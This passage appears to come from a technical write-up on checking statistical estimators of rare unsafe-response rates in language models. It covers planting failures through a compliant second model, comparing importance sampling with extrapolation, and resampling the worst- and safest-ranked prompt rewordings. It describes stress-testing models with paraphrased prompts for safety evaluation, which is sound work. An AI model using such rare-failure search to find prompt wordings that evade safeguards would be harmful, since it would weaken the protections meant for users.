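One check is to plant failures at a known rate and see whether the estimator finds them. For wordings, the tester can treat the use of one rare word as the failure. The formula that Yang and colleagues use for single-token events in responses would also work for a rewriter that writes each wording separately:

$$\mu_v = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\sum_{\ell} D(v\,|\,x_{<\ell})\,\mathbb{1}\{v \notin x_{<\ell}\}\right].$$

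Here $v$ is the word, assumed to be a single token, and $x_{<\ell}$ is the part of the wording before position $\ell$. The sum adds the probability of $v$ at each position until $v$ appears, so the tester can measure a rate of $10^{-9}$ without seeing the word.

To check an estimator that samples responses, the tester can build a system that returns a response from a second, compliant model with probability $10^{-5}$ and the target's response otherwise. If half of the second model's responses are unsafe, which ordinary sampling can establish, the system's failure rate is at least $5 \times 10^{-6}$. The probability of any response under the system is a weighted average of its probabilities under the two models, so importance sampling still works. Building the proposal from the second model would make the test too easy. An estimate far below $5 \times 10^{-6}$ means the estimator has missed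 the planted failures. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the estimator works, because natural failures may be harder to find.

Another check is to compare estimators that fail for different reasons. Importance sampling and extrapolation from a less safe model make a useful pair, whereas two proposals tuned on the same examples probably miss the same paraphrases. If two unbiased estimates differ a hundredfold, the higher one is usually more accurate, because an unbiased estimator can be very likely to give a large underestimate but not a large overestimate. This holds only after someone has read the responses behind the higher estimate and ruled out false alarms.

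Ordinary sampling of new responses to the worst-ranked wordings can expose overestimates. Angell and colleagues drew 200 responses to each selected rewrite and found that the observed rates broadly matched their estimates. If a wording's true failure rate were 2%, the chance of seeing no failures in 200 responses would be less than 2%, so seeing none would cast serious doubt on an estimate of 2%. Their comparison leaves out estimates of zero, so it may omit wordings that produced no failures.

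The wordings ranked safest also need checking. Suppose the estimated rates of 1,000 wordings are all below $10^{-6}$. If the estimates are right, ten ordinary responses to each wording should produce fewer than 0.01 failures in total, on average. Even one confirmed failure is therefore strong evidence that some of the estimates are too low, though finding none is only weak evidence that they are right.

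Repeated runs reveal random error but not a bias that all the runs share. Parulekar and Liu ran splitting and QLD five times on each of 264 tokens. The typical spread between runs was at most 0.10 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.3. But the errors varied between tokens by 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, so many estimates were consistently wrong by large factors.

Changing an assumption between runs is more informative than changing only the random seed. Parulekar and Liu varied how much probability their activation model gave to extreme values, using 12 tokens from the hexadecimal strings. Eleven of the 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low with a normal distribution, but none were with the heaviest tails they tried.
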